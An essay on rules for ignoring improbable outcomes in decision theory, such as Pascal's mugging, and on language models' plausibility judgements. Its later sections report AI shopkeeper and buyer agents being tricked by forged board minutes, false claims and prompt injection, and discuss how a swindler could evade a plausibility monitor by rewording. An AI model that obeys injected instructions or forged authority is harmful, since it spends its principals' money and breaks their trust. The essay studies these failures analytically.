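Refusing has an expected utility of about −10,000, so an agent that considers every possible outcome pays. With t at 3, the agent ignores the possibility of a nuclear strike. Refusing is then worth −0.2 and paying −1, so the agent keeps its wallet, and the stranger can't change this by threatening more people. The agent still takes ordinary dangers into account. If the chance of a knife were one in ten, refusing would be worth −2 and the agent would pay.

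Evidence can bring a dropped state back. Suppose magic powers have rank 6, a hallucination of the sky tearing open has rank 4, and nothing more normal would produce that sight. The sight then has rank 4. Once the agent sees it, the rank of the powers falls to 6 − 4 = 2, which is below the threshold. The agent, which no promise could move before, now multiplies its credence in the powers by whatever number the mugger names, so a large enough promise will always move it.

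### Dividing a risk into parts

A risk that the agent has to count can't disappear when someone divides it into smaller risks. If "A or B" has a rank of t or below, so does at least one of A and B. In the asbestos example, two small risks each fell below a probability threshold that their sum exceeded. With ranks, at least one type of asbestos must have the same rank as asbestos in general.

The rules also give every ticket in a fair lottery rank 0, however many tickets there are. Some ticket has to win, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or ticket 3…" has rank 0, and each ticket is as normal as every other. Smith wants this result because of a case in which someone takes a revolver at random from a huge pile that contains a single bullet, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, a death is less likely than on a short drive to a pharmacy. Yet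 most people would make the drive to buy painkillers for a friend, and would not pull the trigger for the same reward. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as brake failure, but a fatal shot would not, because the bullet had to be somewhere in the pile.

Dividing a possibility into smaller ones can still change the agent's decision in one way. "The bus is late" might have rank 1 because of ordinary traffic, but it also includes the bus being late because of an earthquake. Listing the earthquake separately lets the agent ignore it. Smith proved that this process ends. Once each item on the list contains possibilities of only one rank, dividing it further doesn't change the decision, because the parts have the same rank, stay on the same side of the threshold, and have probabilities that add up to the same total.

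Because a fair lottery has no abnormal outcomes, Smith's rule does not protect an agent against extreme gambles that depend on ordinary chance. Every run of heads in the St. Petersburg game has rank 0, so the expected payout is still infinite. If the devil's tickets are genuine draws from a fair lottery, an agent with unbounded utility makes all 50,000 trades. The rule is useful against people who make outlandish claims, but an honest casino with unlimited funds could still ruin the agent with gambles like these.

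### Twenty supports under one roof

Smith raises a harder case, in which 20 supports hold up the roof of an earthquake-damaged building and the roof comes down if any of them fails. Inspectors have tested each support carefully, so a failure would need a special explanation. If each support has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that the roof falls is about 18%. But the rank of "at least one support fails" is only the lowest of the 20 individual failure ranks, so an agent that may ignore each support's failure may also ignore the collapse and move in.

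The comparison with exponents fails here because many small probabilities can add up to a large one, whereas a possibility has the lowest rank of any of its parts and so is never more normal than its most normal part.

The agent could ignore only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable. Smith replies that somebody could divide the collapse into parts, according to which support fails and at what second, until each part was improbable enough to ignore. A limit on the total probability of everything the agent ignores might work better, since dividing the outcomes further wouldn't change that total. The programmer could also choose a stricter t for buildings, but Smith admits this looks arbitrary without an independent reason, and he leaves the problem open.

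### Paint, ticks and radon

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), who had already criticised probability thresholds, raised three objections to Smith's theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

The first case is an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. For example, a town is choosing between two playground paints that cost the same and are equally good, except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition.

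| | Ordinary state 1 | Ordinary state 2 | A child with the condition comes to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky paint | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the last state has a rank above t, both paints have a value of 1, and the agent may choose the risky one even though the safe one costs nothing extra. Smith says he could accept this, since an agent that may ignore a state may also treat the two paints as equal. He also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility, which would make the agent pick the safe paint.

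The tie-break is an improvement, but it works only for exact ties. If the safe paint costs slightly more and is worth 0.99 in every state, the risky paint wins by 1 to 0.99 and the agent never uses the tie-break.

That makes the objection about cheap precautions more pressing. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that diabetes, Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are all abnormal by definition, yet doctors can treat them cheaply. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has the right symptoms, the absence of the disease would need more explanation than its presence. Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this reply and offered the example of early Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that may cause no clear symptoms. Smith thinks someone booking a trip abroad with no rash, fever or known tick bite may ignore the chance of having Lyme disease, but that finding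 a bite would change this.

The answer is convincing for a traveller but less so for a health service. Many countries test all newborn babies for an underactive thyroid, which affects roughly one in 2,000 to 4,000 and often causes no obvious symptoms at first. The test is cheap, and early treatment prevents brain damage. If doctors may ignore the disease in each healthy-looking baby, then by the rule for "A or B" they may ignore it in 100,000 such babies, although about 25 to 50 will have it. Smith could reply that being born with the disease is like drawing a losing ticket, so doctors have to count it. Lundgren and Stefánsson consider the same reply for cancers that arise by random fluctuation, but they doubt that it fits the bus example. Random fluctuations in traffic may also make a bus late, yet Smith treats a delay as needing a special explanation.

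The remaining objection, from Lundgren and Stefánsson, is that the agent would ignore the severe risks that matter most. Some building materials release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in tiny amounts. Extreme levels are both more dangerous and more abnormal than ordinary ones, so they argue that the agent would ignore them. Smith replies that statistics alone, such as a low average, don't make a high reading need special explanation. If inspectors had tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and the agent might then ignore it.

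Smith's theory sometimes lets an agent ignore a possible catastrophe, and he thinks it should. In an example he takes from Balfour, a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting urgent negotiations and indirectly starting a nuclear war. In an expected utility calculation, this risk could easily outweigh the prices and the length of the drive, but Smith thinks the shopper may leave it out.

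### Smith's later work

Smith also states in his reply to Lundgren and Stefánsson that an agent may follow either ordinary expected utility or the version that drops abnormal states. Paying the mugger is therefore still rational on his theory if it maximises ordinary expected utility. A programmer who wanted an agent that always refuses to pay would have to require it to drop those states.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) applies the distinction between probability and normality to the ethics of exposing others to risk. In the revolver case, Smith holds that the person who pulls the trigger wrongs the victim even if the gun doesn't fire.

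*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) models the view that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one innocent death. Expected utility theory can express this by giving a death infinite disutility, but then any chance of death is infinitely bad. If three drugs all cure a fatal disease but have chances of killing the patient of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory rates them as equally good. Smith instead gives each outcome several numbers, and the agent compares deaths first and considers headaches only if there is a tie. This alone would still forbid driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, because of the chance of a fatal crash, so the agent drops abnormal outcomes before the comparison.

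The 2026 paper answers an objection from Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson about rank 0. A possibility has rank 0 if it is true in at least one of the most normal ways the world could be. Rain, no rain and something that is certain to happen can all have rank 0. If rank 0 means the highest possible risk, all three are equally risky, which is hard to believe.

Smith now extends the scale in the other direction. He sorts the ways the world could be into nested groups, with the most normal in the smallest. The risk of P is the number of groups in which P is true throughout, minus the number in which it is false throughout. For someone who wakes up behind closed curtains with no information about the weather, the risk of rain is 0, the midpoint of the scale. If they hear drops on the window and find a soaked umbrella by the door, the risk is positive, because a dry day would now need explaining.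 This makes the scale more natural, but the order of normality stays the same, so an agent that ignored the mugger before would still do so. Smith also says it is essential to the theory that ranks don't add up, so the roof remains a problem.

### Outcomes that don't fit one's model of the world

Kaczmarek also starts from Pritchard's observation that a very improbable event can happen in a world much like ours. Kaczmarek's first idea is to measure how far an outcome is from the agent's *model*, its best understanding of the laws of nature and of what has happened so far. The distance is how much the agent would have to change the model if the outcome occurred.

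Ten heads in a row would require no great change, because a coin has to land one way or the other each time. If invisible goblins caused gravity's effects, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but people would be wrong about the laws of nature, which Kaczmarek counts as the largest kind of change. A brain in a vat might be right about the laws but wrong about nearly everything else, and that possibility is also distant. The first version of his rule lets the agent ignore any outcome that is distant enough.

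This version fails for an agent that is unsure which model is right. Suppose it gives a credence of one half to each of two theories of quantum gravity, string theory and loop quantum gravity. An outcome has a distance of 1 if string theory is right and 100 if loop quantum gravity is. Its expected distance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

If 50.5 is far enough to ignore, the agent may switch on a homemade device that has an even chance of destroying the world, because under one of the two theories the device would do nothing.

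A higher cut-off would prevent that mistake but not others. Kaczmarek imagines an agent with three models and a cut-off of 100. The table gives the distance of three possible events on each model.

| Event | Model 1 (credence 0.49) | Model 2 (credence 0.49) | Model 3 (credence 0.02) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| E₂ | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| E₃ | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

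Kaczmarek's paper gives the middle figure as 98.2, an error that doesn't affect the argument. The agent may ignore E₁ and E₃ and treat E₂ as certain. But the only model that supports E₂ has a credence of 0.02, while E₁ and E₃ each fit a model with a credence of 0.49. Averaging the distances favours an event that is moderately far from both likely models over events that fit one of them perfectly.

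Kaczmarek therefore brings probability back, but applies it to models. An *outlandish* outcome is one that happens only in models the agent scarcely believes, and that together receive a tiny share of its credence. The agent may ignore such outcomes. If δ is the largest share that counts as tiny, the condition is

(total credence of all models in which the outcome could happen) ≤ δ

The agent now has to count E₁, E₃ and the homemade device. It may ignore the magician's spell, whatever number he names, because the spell works only in models with magic. Snow in Los Angeles happens in the model that nearly everyone believes, so the agent has to calculate the expected value of the warlord's offer and accept it.

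### How much depends on the list of models

The rule works only if models have no exceptions. Otherwise an agent might give high credence to the model "the known laws hold, except that one man in a quadrillion can do magic", and magic would no longer be outlandish. After an objection from Andrew Warren, Kaczmarek accepts that this commits him to denying that miracles can happen within a model.

The problem of dividing up a risk also returns here, though not for Smith's ranks. Suppose two rival theories predict the same disaster and each has a credence just below δ. An agent that lists the disaster as one outcome has to count it, but an agent that lists "disaster as the first theory predicts" and "disaster as the second theory predicts" separately may ignore both.

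Yudkowsky's mugger is also harder to dismiss than Kaczmarek's magician, because he says that our world is a computer simulation, a possibility some philosophers take seriously. An agent that gave 5% credence to models in which someone outside our world runs it and can interfere with it could not call his powers outlandish. It would have to divide those models further, for instance by whether their operators ask people in alleys for five dollars, and whether the mugger's claim counted as outlandish would depend on how finely it divided them. Smith's theory does better here, because the operator's need for the money would take a great deal of explaining even in a simulation.

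Kaczmarek also notes that an agent that may ignore outlandish prizes, but doesn't have to, could choose the worse of two bets. If both bets are outlandish and equally likely to pay off, but one has twice the reward, the agent could ignore the larger prize and count the smaller one. Smith's formula prevents this because it drops either all the abnormal states or none. Kaczmarek could avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to gamble on any outlandish prize, but he leans towards allowing such gambles.

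### Where the two theories disagree

The table compares the verdicts. "May ignore" assumes a suitable threshold.

| Possibility | Smith | Kaczmarek |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's spell saves a quadrillion people | May ignore | May ignore |
| A fair coin lands heads 46 times in a row | Must count | Must count |
| Snow falls on Los Angeles at dawn | Depends on the evidence | Must count |
| A drive to the shops starts a nuclear war | May ignore | Must count |
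| One of 20 tested supports fails and the roof falls | May ignore | Must count |

Kaczmarek thinks that he and Smith disagree about Moonshot. As he reads Smith, an agent may treat the chance of saving the children as zero, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would need a special explanation. Smith's answer about radon suggests that this does not always hold. If the agent knows only that snow is rare there, its evidence is purely statistical, which isn't enough to make an event abnormal. If it has also seen a forecast of a warm, dry week, snow would need explaining. Even then, snow would surely need less explanation than magic, so a programmer could set t between the two and get both of the popular answers.

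Kaczmarek's rule works better for the roof, since metal supports fail in any model an agent is likely to believe. For the same reason, the agent has to consider the envoy's car before it goes shopping. Kaczmarek claims only that his rule stops a mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely, because a large enough promise eventually exceeds what anyone could do in the world as we know it. Balfour's man in the pub, who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, may never have to exceed that limit.

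### Who supplies the ranks and the models?

To apply Smith's rule, a programmer must rank every state relative to every body of evidence the agent might have. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects that Smith's definition only replaces the question of how abnormal an event is with the question of how special its explanation would have to be. It adds that in an abnormal situation, abnormal events may need no special explanation, while normal ones might. Smith can handle the second point by ranking events relative to the evidence, but somebody still has to produce those ranks. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash by counting crashes, but they have no similar records of how much explanation each crash needed.

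The same paper argues that rules of this kind underrate radical change. Telephones, aircraft and computers transformed the world, and much of what they led to would have looked very abnormal beforehand. These rules count the more abnormal of two equally probable and equally severe dangers as smaller, even if it is made slightly worse, so someone who always prioritised the "larger" risk would gradually make the world worse. The argument has less force against Smith, who weighs outcomes by probability once they are below the threshold, but an agent following Smith's rule could still ignore the worse danger if its rank was just above t. Kaczmarek's rule can handle new machines that obey known physics, but it has more trouble with discoveries such as the heat of radium, which fit no model that physicists believed at the time.

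Someone also has to choose the threshold. Smith treats it as an input, and suggests that our judgements about which preferences are rational could help to set a probability threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson complain that if people can move the threshold whenever they dislike the result, they can exclude more or less whatever they think they should exclude. A programmer who chose t so that the agent ignored the mugger would be relying on the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. In 2025 Smith wrote that he didn't assume an agent could always follow his decision rule. For him, it was enough if theorists could use it to identify which actions are permissible.

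Kaczmarek's rule is closer to something a computer could calculate, because it uses only credences, a cut-off and a test of whether an outcome can happen in a given model. But Solomonoff's programs would not work as the models. The programs that output 46 heads have a combined weight equal to the agent's probability of seeing 46 heads, so the rule would become an ordinary probability threshold. To distinguish scarcely believed models from improbable outcomes, the programmer needs models that contain chances of their own, such as a model of the weather in which snow is rare. The programmer must then decide which of the agent's uncertainties are chances within a model and which are doubts about whether the model is true.

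## What language models learn about plausibility

Smith's rule needs a rank for every possibility, and Connell and Keane's program needs an entry for every verb. Nobody could write all of these by hand. But people have already written a great deal of text that draws on the same knowledge. A *language model* is a program that has learned from such text to predict which words come next. Instead of stating a criterion for plausibility, a programmer could have an agent consult a language model.

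### Sentence probabilities and direct questions

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole sentence is

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and so on. A programmer can calculate this for two sentences and treat the one with the higher probability as more plausible. Researchers often use the negative logarithm of the probability, called *surprisal*, which is higher for less expected words. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

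The programmer can also ask the model whether something could happen. This works better with models trained to follow instructions. A *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, might follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

The probability of a sentence differs from the probability of the event it describes. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), plausibility depends on how likely something is to occur in the world, not in text. People seldom write that somebody breathed, although everyone breathes, and they write novels about dragons, which don't exist. An event can also be plausible for a general category but not for a specific case, or the reverse. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does. A language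 model has to learn these differences from text.

### Baking a cake inside a sigh

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, tested whether people and language models divide up unlikely events the same way. They wrote the beginnings of 70 phrases, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an *inconceivable* ending. An inconceivable event makes no sense in any world, even one with magic. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the events into these categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider scored from 0 to 100.

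| Category | Example ending | People who chose the intended category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People usually distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they rated both about equally unlikely. They therefore can't have sorted the events just by applying cut-offs to their reported likelihoods. Hu and colleagues leave open whether people see a difference in kind or use some finer scale that the slider didn't capture.

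The researchers then measured the surprisal of each ending in five base models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the largest of which has 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns. In every model, the average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. A simpler program that counted how often words occurred together in 2.6 trillion tokens could not separate these four categories, so the language models had learned more than which words tend to occur together.

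The language model OLMo-7B, examined at ten stages of its training, began to separate the impossible from the inconceivable before it separated the improbable from the impossible. Young children also find the improbable and the impossible hard to tell apart, though this resemblance doesn't show that children and models learn in the same way.

### Who discovered the cure?

An average over 70 phrases can come out in the right order even if a model gets many of the individual comparisons wrong. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests individual comparisons, including some chosen to be misleading. It takes sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and replaces the last word with one of four others. A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though neither is typical, but a medication or a stamp could not. "Patient" and "medication"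 are also related to disease, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

A model passed a comparison if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Random guessing would score 50%. Each kind of comparison had 154 English pairs, and the table shows the results for two of the models.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
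| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| patient | medication | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8% |

In the last comparison, where the topic favours the impossible word, all 40 models for which Michaelov and colleagues list English scores did worse than chance, and the best scored 42.6%. The models that had learned Mandarin did no better than chance on similar Mandarin sentences.

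The researchers tested ten sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 stages of training. The models generally improved with training on the other English comparisons, but on the comparison between the guest and the medication they never rose above chance, and the larger ones if anything got worse.

These results cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that needs a mind. The researchers also tested only base models and didn't ask them any questions. A model that gives "medication" a higher probability might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

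### Reading the judgement inside the model

A language model may also contain information about plausibility that doesn't show up in its predictions. The model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, then updates the list in a series of steps called layers. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in these lists that separate the categories from *Shades of Zero*.

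To separate the probable from the impossible, for example, they gave a model a probable sentence and its impossible counterpart. They took the list of numbers at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one list from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave a direction:

v = average of (h_probable − h_impossible)

where h is the list for a sentence. To judge a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's list by v, number by number, and added up the products. The sentence with the higher total counted as the probable one.

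In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did. This was also true of the misleading sentences, some of which came from the collection Michaelov and colleagues had used for their English tests. Smaller models did worse.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The examples below are from Gemma 2 9B, which scored lowest on the guest and the medication.

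| Someone is about to… | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability | People who said it was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The sentence probabilities hardly distinguish being awake for five hours from being awake for five years, while the directions put all three periods in the right order. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but the directions also did better across the whole set. The researchers had to fit both sets of predictions to people's answers about other events.

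The three studies are therefore compatible. The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on whether the event is possible, how typical it is, how well the words suit the topic and how common the words are. These factors usually agree, and the model then ranks plausible events above implausible ones. But when the words for an implausible event suit the topic better, the model can rank it above a plausible one. An agent that deals with swindlers should expect such wording, because the swindler chooses the words.

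A further experiment suggests that a model's answers can also be less accurate than its internal state. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained to follow instructions, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles. Each puzzle had a sensible counterpart. For example, a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle was paired with a square drawn inside a circle. The model flagged 93% of the problematic statements but accepted only 7 of the 17 sensible ones. An agent that relied on those answers would refuse many good offers.

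Lee could tell the sensible statements from the others more accurately by examining the model's internal numbers than by using its answers. The accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of statement, was 79% with the internal numbers and 67% with the answers. This doesn't show that the model uses the information in those numbers when it answers. Lepori and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that changing a model's numbers along the directions they identified changes what it writes, which would suggest that the model does use those directions.

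### Tests from 2026

Stronger language models judge plausibility better. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 sentences on a four-point scale from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, somebody catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, which is clearly plausible for a goalie, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina.

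OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. The model scored 0.530 on Cohen's kappa and the students 0.529, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the six models tested, only GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close enough to the students to pass the researchers' main test. But on sentences like the one about the hockey player, even the best model was right only 57% of the time. The students also disagreed most about these sentences, so some of the sentences may not have a correct answer.

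Models still have more trouble when plausibility depends on context. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model gave ordinary plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones. The researchers then added context in which an implausible sentence made sense and checked whether the sentence's probability rose. The results varied by model, and contexts with an unusual character raised the probability more often than contexts with an unrealistic setting.

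*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested whether plausibility helps readers resolve an ambiguity in Turkish. The English phrase "the owner of the dog that barked" is ambiguous in a similar way, and most people would assume that the dog barked. Native Turkish speakers chose a reading 38.9 percentage points more often when general knowledge favoured it. Three language models showed a weaker and less consistent effect, and in one of them it was reversed.

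*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability they would assign to each of 11 expressions, such as "possible" and "improbable". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave higher numbers than people for negative ones like "unlikely". The difference would rarely matter in conversation, but it would matter to an agent that converted "unlikely" into a credence in the mugger's powers and multiplied that by the number of lives.

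### The shop that sold metal cubes at a loss

An agent can judge sentences well and still make bad deals. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. It could search the web, set prices, order stock and talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees.

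Claudius lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It gave discount codes to people who asked for them and gave some items away. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

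Claudius also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It only promised to keep the request in mind. It didn't question the offer or ask for the money in advance, as a suspicious shopkeeper might have, so suspicion apparently wasn't why it missed the sale.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, collect money before ordering and keep records of its customers. It also had a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Over time, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

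It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

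Employees could still trick the new version. One claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the manager, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until somebody told them about a US law from 1958 that bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

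Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try. According to the newspaper, one reporter forged minutes in which the board suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents discussed the document, accepted it and made everything in the machine free.

Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to treat customers like friends. If so, better judgement about plausibility would not have been enough to prevent them. Claudius might have doubted the story about the vote if someone had asked whether it was true, but a customer was asking for a favour. An agent can use what it knows about doubtful claims only if it notices that a request depends on one.

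### Agents as customers

Microsoft researchers studied buyers as well as sellers in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November 2025. In their main experiments, agents for 100 customers shopped among 300 businesses, which also had agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first adequate offer, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by offering something better.

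The researchers also had some businesses cheat. A restaurant might claim awards it had never won, invent numbers of satisfied customers or warn of food poisoning at its competitors. Others used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to the customer's agent in a message. None of this affected the choices of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive injections. Agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used prompt injection, and those on the two smaller models also paid it more after reading its false claims about awards or customer numbers.

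Prompt injection works when an agent mistakes a stranger's text for its owner's instructions, and it doesn't depend on an implausible claim. The fake awards are closer to the mugger's story, but they are plausible, since some restaurants do win awards. To reject them, an agent would have to check them or consider why the restaurant was mentioning them.

Other tests from 2025 involved outright fraud. The security company Guardio set up a fake Walmart website and asked Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some attempts the agent became suspicious or asked the user to finish the purchase. In others it filled in the user's saved address and card details and bought the watch. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated business test, some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before agreeing on an order, and the supplier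 turned out to have gone out of business.

AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The tests also measure something different from the experiments on phantom costs, which changed only how generous an offer was. Offering an agent the same construction job at $15, $35 and $960 an hour would show whether it has learned suspicion of overly generous offers. A good agent would ask more questions as the pay rose and become less suspicious if it found a believable reason for the high pay.

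### Would being cheated teach an agent suspicion?

In a 2011 online discussion of the mugging, one commenter argued that ordinary reinforcement learning should be enough to deal with extraordinary claims. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. An agent that believes everything it hears will lose money to swindlers, so it should learn to investigate first. Anthropic similarly suggested rewarding Claudius for good business decisions and discouraging it from selling heavy metals at a loss.

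This would probably work against ordinary swindlers, who cheat often enough for an agent to learn from its losses. It might even work against the mugger. Suppose an agent meets a million muggers in training, pays each of them five dollars and never gets anything back. It will learn to keep its money. The amounts they promise make no difference, because the training rewards what the agent receives, not what it expected.

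But the agent won't have learned that paying the mugger lowers expected utility. Even a billion broken promises are compatible with an honesty rate of about 3 in a billion, and at that rate a promise to save 10³⁰ lives would still be worth far more than five dollars. The trained agent refuses out of habit, without doing this calculation. A language model that can reason step by step might do the calculation and decide to pay.

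Someone in the same discussion asked whether such an agent would also learn to pick up pennies in front of a steamroller. Suppose each penny carries a one in a million chance of a fatal accident. An agent that practises 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never having an accident. If it has none, it will learn that picking up pennies is safe, just as it learned that muggers don't pay. Training on actual results teaches an agent to disregard whatever has not happened yet, including engine failures and other rare disasters it ought to prepare for.

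The first commenter replied that what the agent learns depends on its utility function. That is true only if the training includes the disaster, since a large penalty has no effect on an agent that never receives it. A programmer can fix this by simulating accidents much more often than they occur, but then has to decide which rare events to simulate. They would include the steamroller and perhaps the snow in Los Angeles, and leave out the mugger who keeps his word. If they included him, with a reward in proportion to the lives he saves, the agent would learn to pay. So the programmer is deciding which possibilities deserve attention, which the plausibility criterion was supposed to do.

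A habit learned from examples may also fail on new cases. An agent that has lost money to a thousand fake investment schemes may have learned to avoid guaranteed returns, or to avoid messages with spelling mistakes. If every fraudulent message in training contained spelling mistakes, both habits would work equally well there, but the second would fail once swindlers corrected their spelling or used a language model to write the messages. Training can also make an agent too suspicious, so that it turns away a real customer who offers $100 for a six-pack.

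A programmer can read the condition in a written rule and see what it depends on. Seeing what a trained model depends on is much harder, but possible. Using the directions that Lepori and colleagues found, a programmer could monitor an agent's internal state and stop it from paying whenever the story it was reading looked impossible. But the monitor would depend on the labels in the examples that defined the directions, and people agreed with the researchers' labels for improbable and impossible events only 55% and 63% of the time, respectively. A swindler could also look for wordings that the monitor missed.

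### Learned judgement on the four tests

How an agent uses learned judgement determines whether it refuses the mugger at every number. If it takes its credence from the probability of the mugger's sentence, the mugger wins, as he does against the complexity prior. If the model assigns "googolplex" a probability a billion times lower than "thousand" at that point in the sentence, the credence falls by a factor of a billion, but the promised reward grows by far more.

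Learning a number from people's ratings doesn't help either. People gave impossible events an average rating of 5 out of 100, and the formula that Lepori and colleagues fitted to people's answers gave 25% for staying awake for five years. These figures are useful for sorting events, but neither is meant as a credence, and an agent that multiplied either one by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would pay the mugger.

The agent does better if it rejects any offer that the model classifies as impossible. A larger number then helps the mugger only if it changes the model's classification. But he can keep rewording his story until the classification changes. If each new version independently has a one in 100 chance of getting past the model, 300 versions give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Employees had months to try things on Claudius, and a swindler with a language model could try 300 versions in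 minutes.

An agent that relied on sentence probability would struggle to accept worthwhile long shots, because possible but unusual events can score below impossible ones that suit the topic. A strong question-answering model would probably answer correctly that it can snow in Los Angeles and that spells don't work. The agent would still need ordinary probabilities to distinguish tossing one head from tossing 46 in a row. Combining the two would be much like Kaczmarek's rule, with the language model used to determine which outcomes fit the world as we know it.

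Both evidence and unsupported claims can change a language model's judgement. The model's answer depends on the text it is given, and in a conversation the mugger writes much of that text. Claudius accepted an employee's word about a vote, and later accepted forged minutes. Anyone can type a set of minutes, so receiving them should hardly have raised Claudius's credence that a board had met. To pass this test, an agent would have to ask how easily someone could have produced the evidence if the story were false, as Jaynes did with claims of telepathy.

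"Ask a sensible person" failed the last test because it relies on a person's judgement, but a language model can take that person's place. A computer can follow the instruction "Put this question to this model, and refuse if the answer is no" without anyone's help, so learned judgement passes the test as worded. But Yudkowsky wanted to know what made him judge that he shouldn't pay, and a model that answers correctly has only copied the judgement from people who couldn't explain it either. If the agent refused an offer it should have accepted, the programmer would have no line in the rule to correct, and would have to train the model on more examples and see whether its answer changed.

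## Cases that written criteria get wrong

When a written rule gives a wrong answer, a programmer can find the line responsible and change it. But more mistakes are likely after each correction, because nobody can list every exception, some absurd claims are true, a swindler can avoid saying anything absurd, and an agent that searches hard enough will find cases the rule doesn't cover.

### A rowboat without oars

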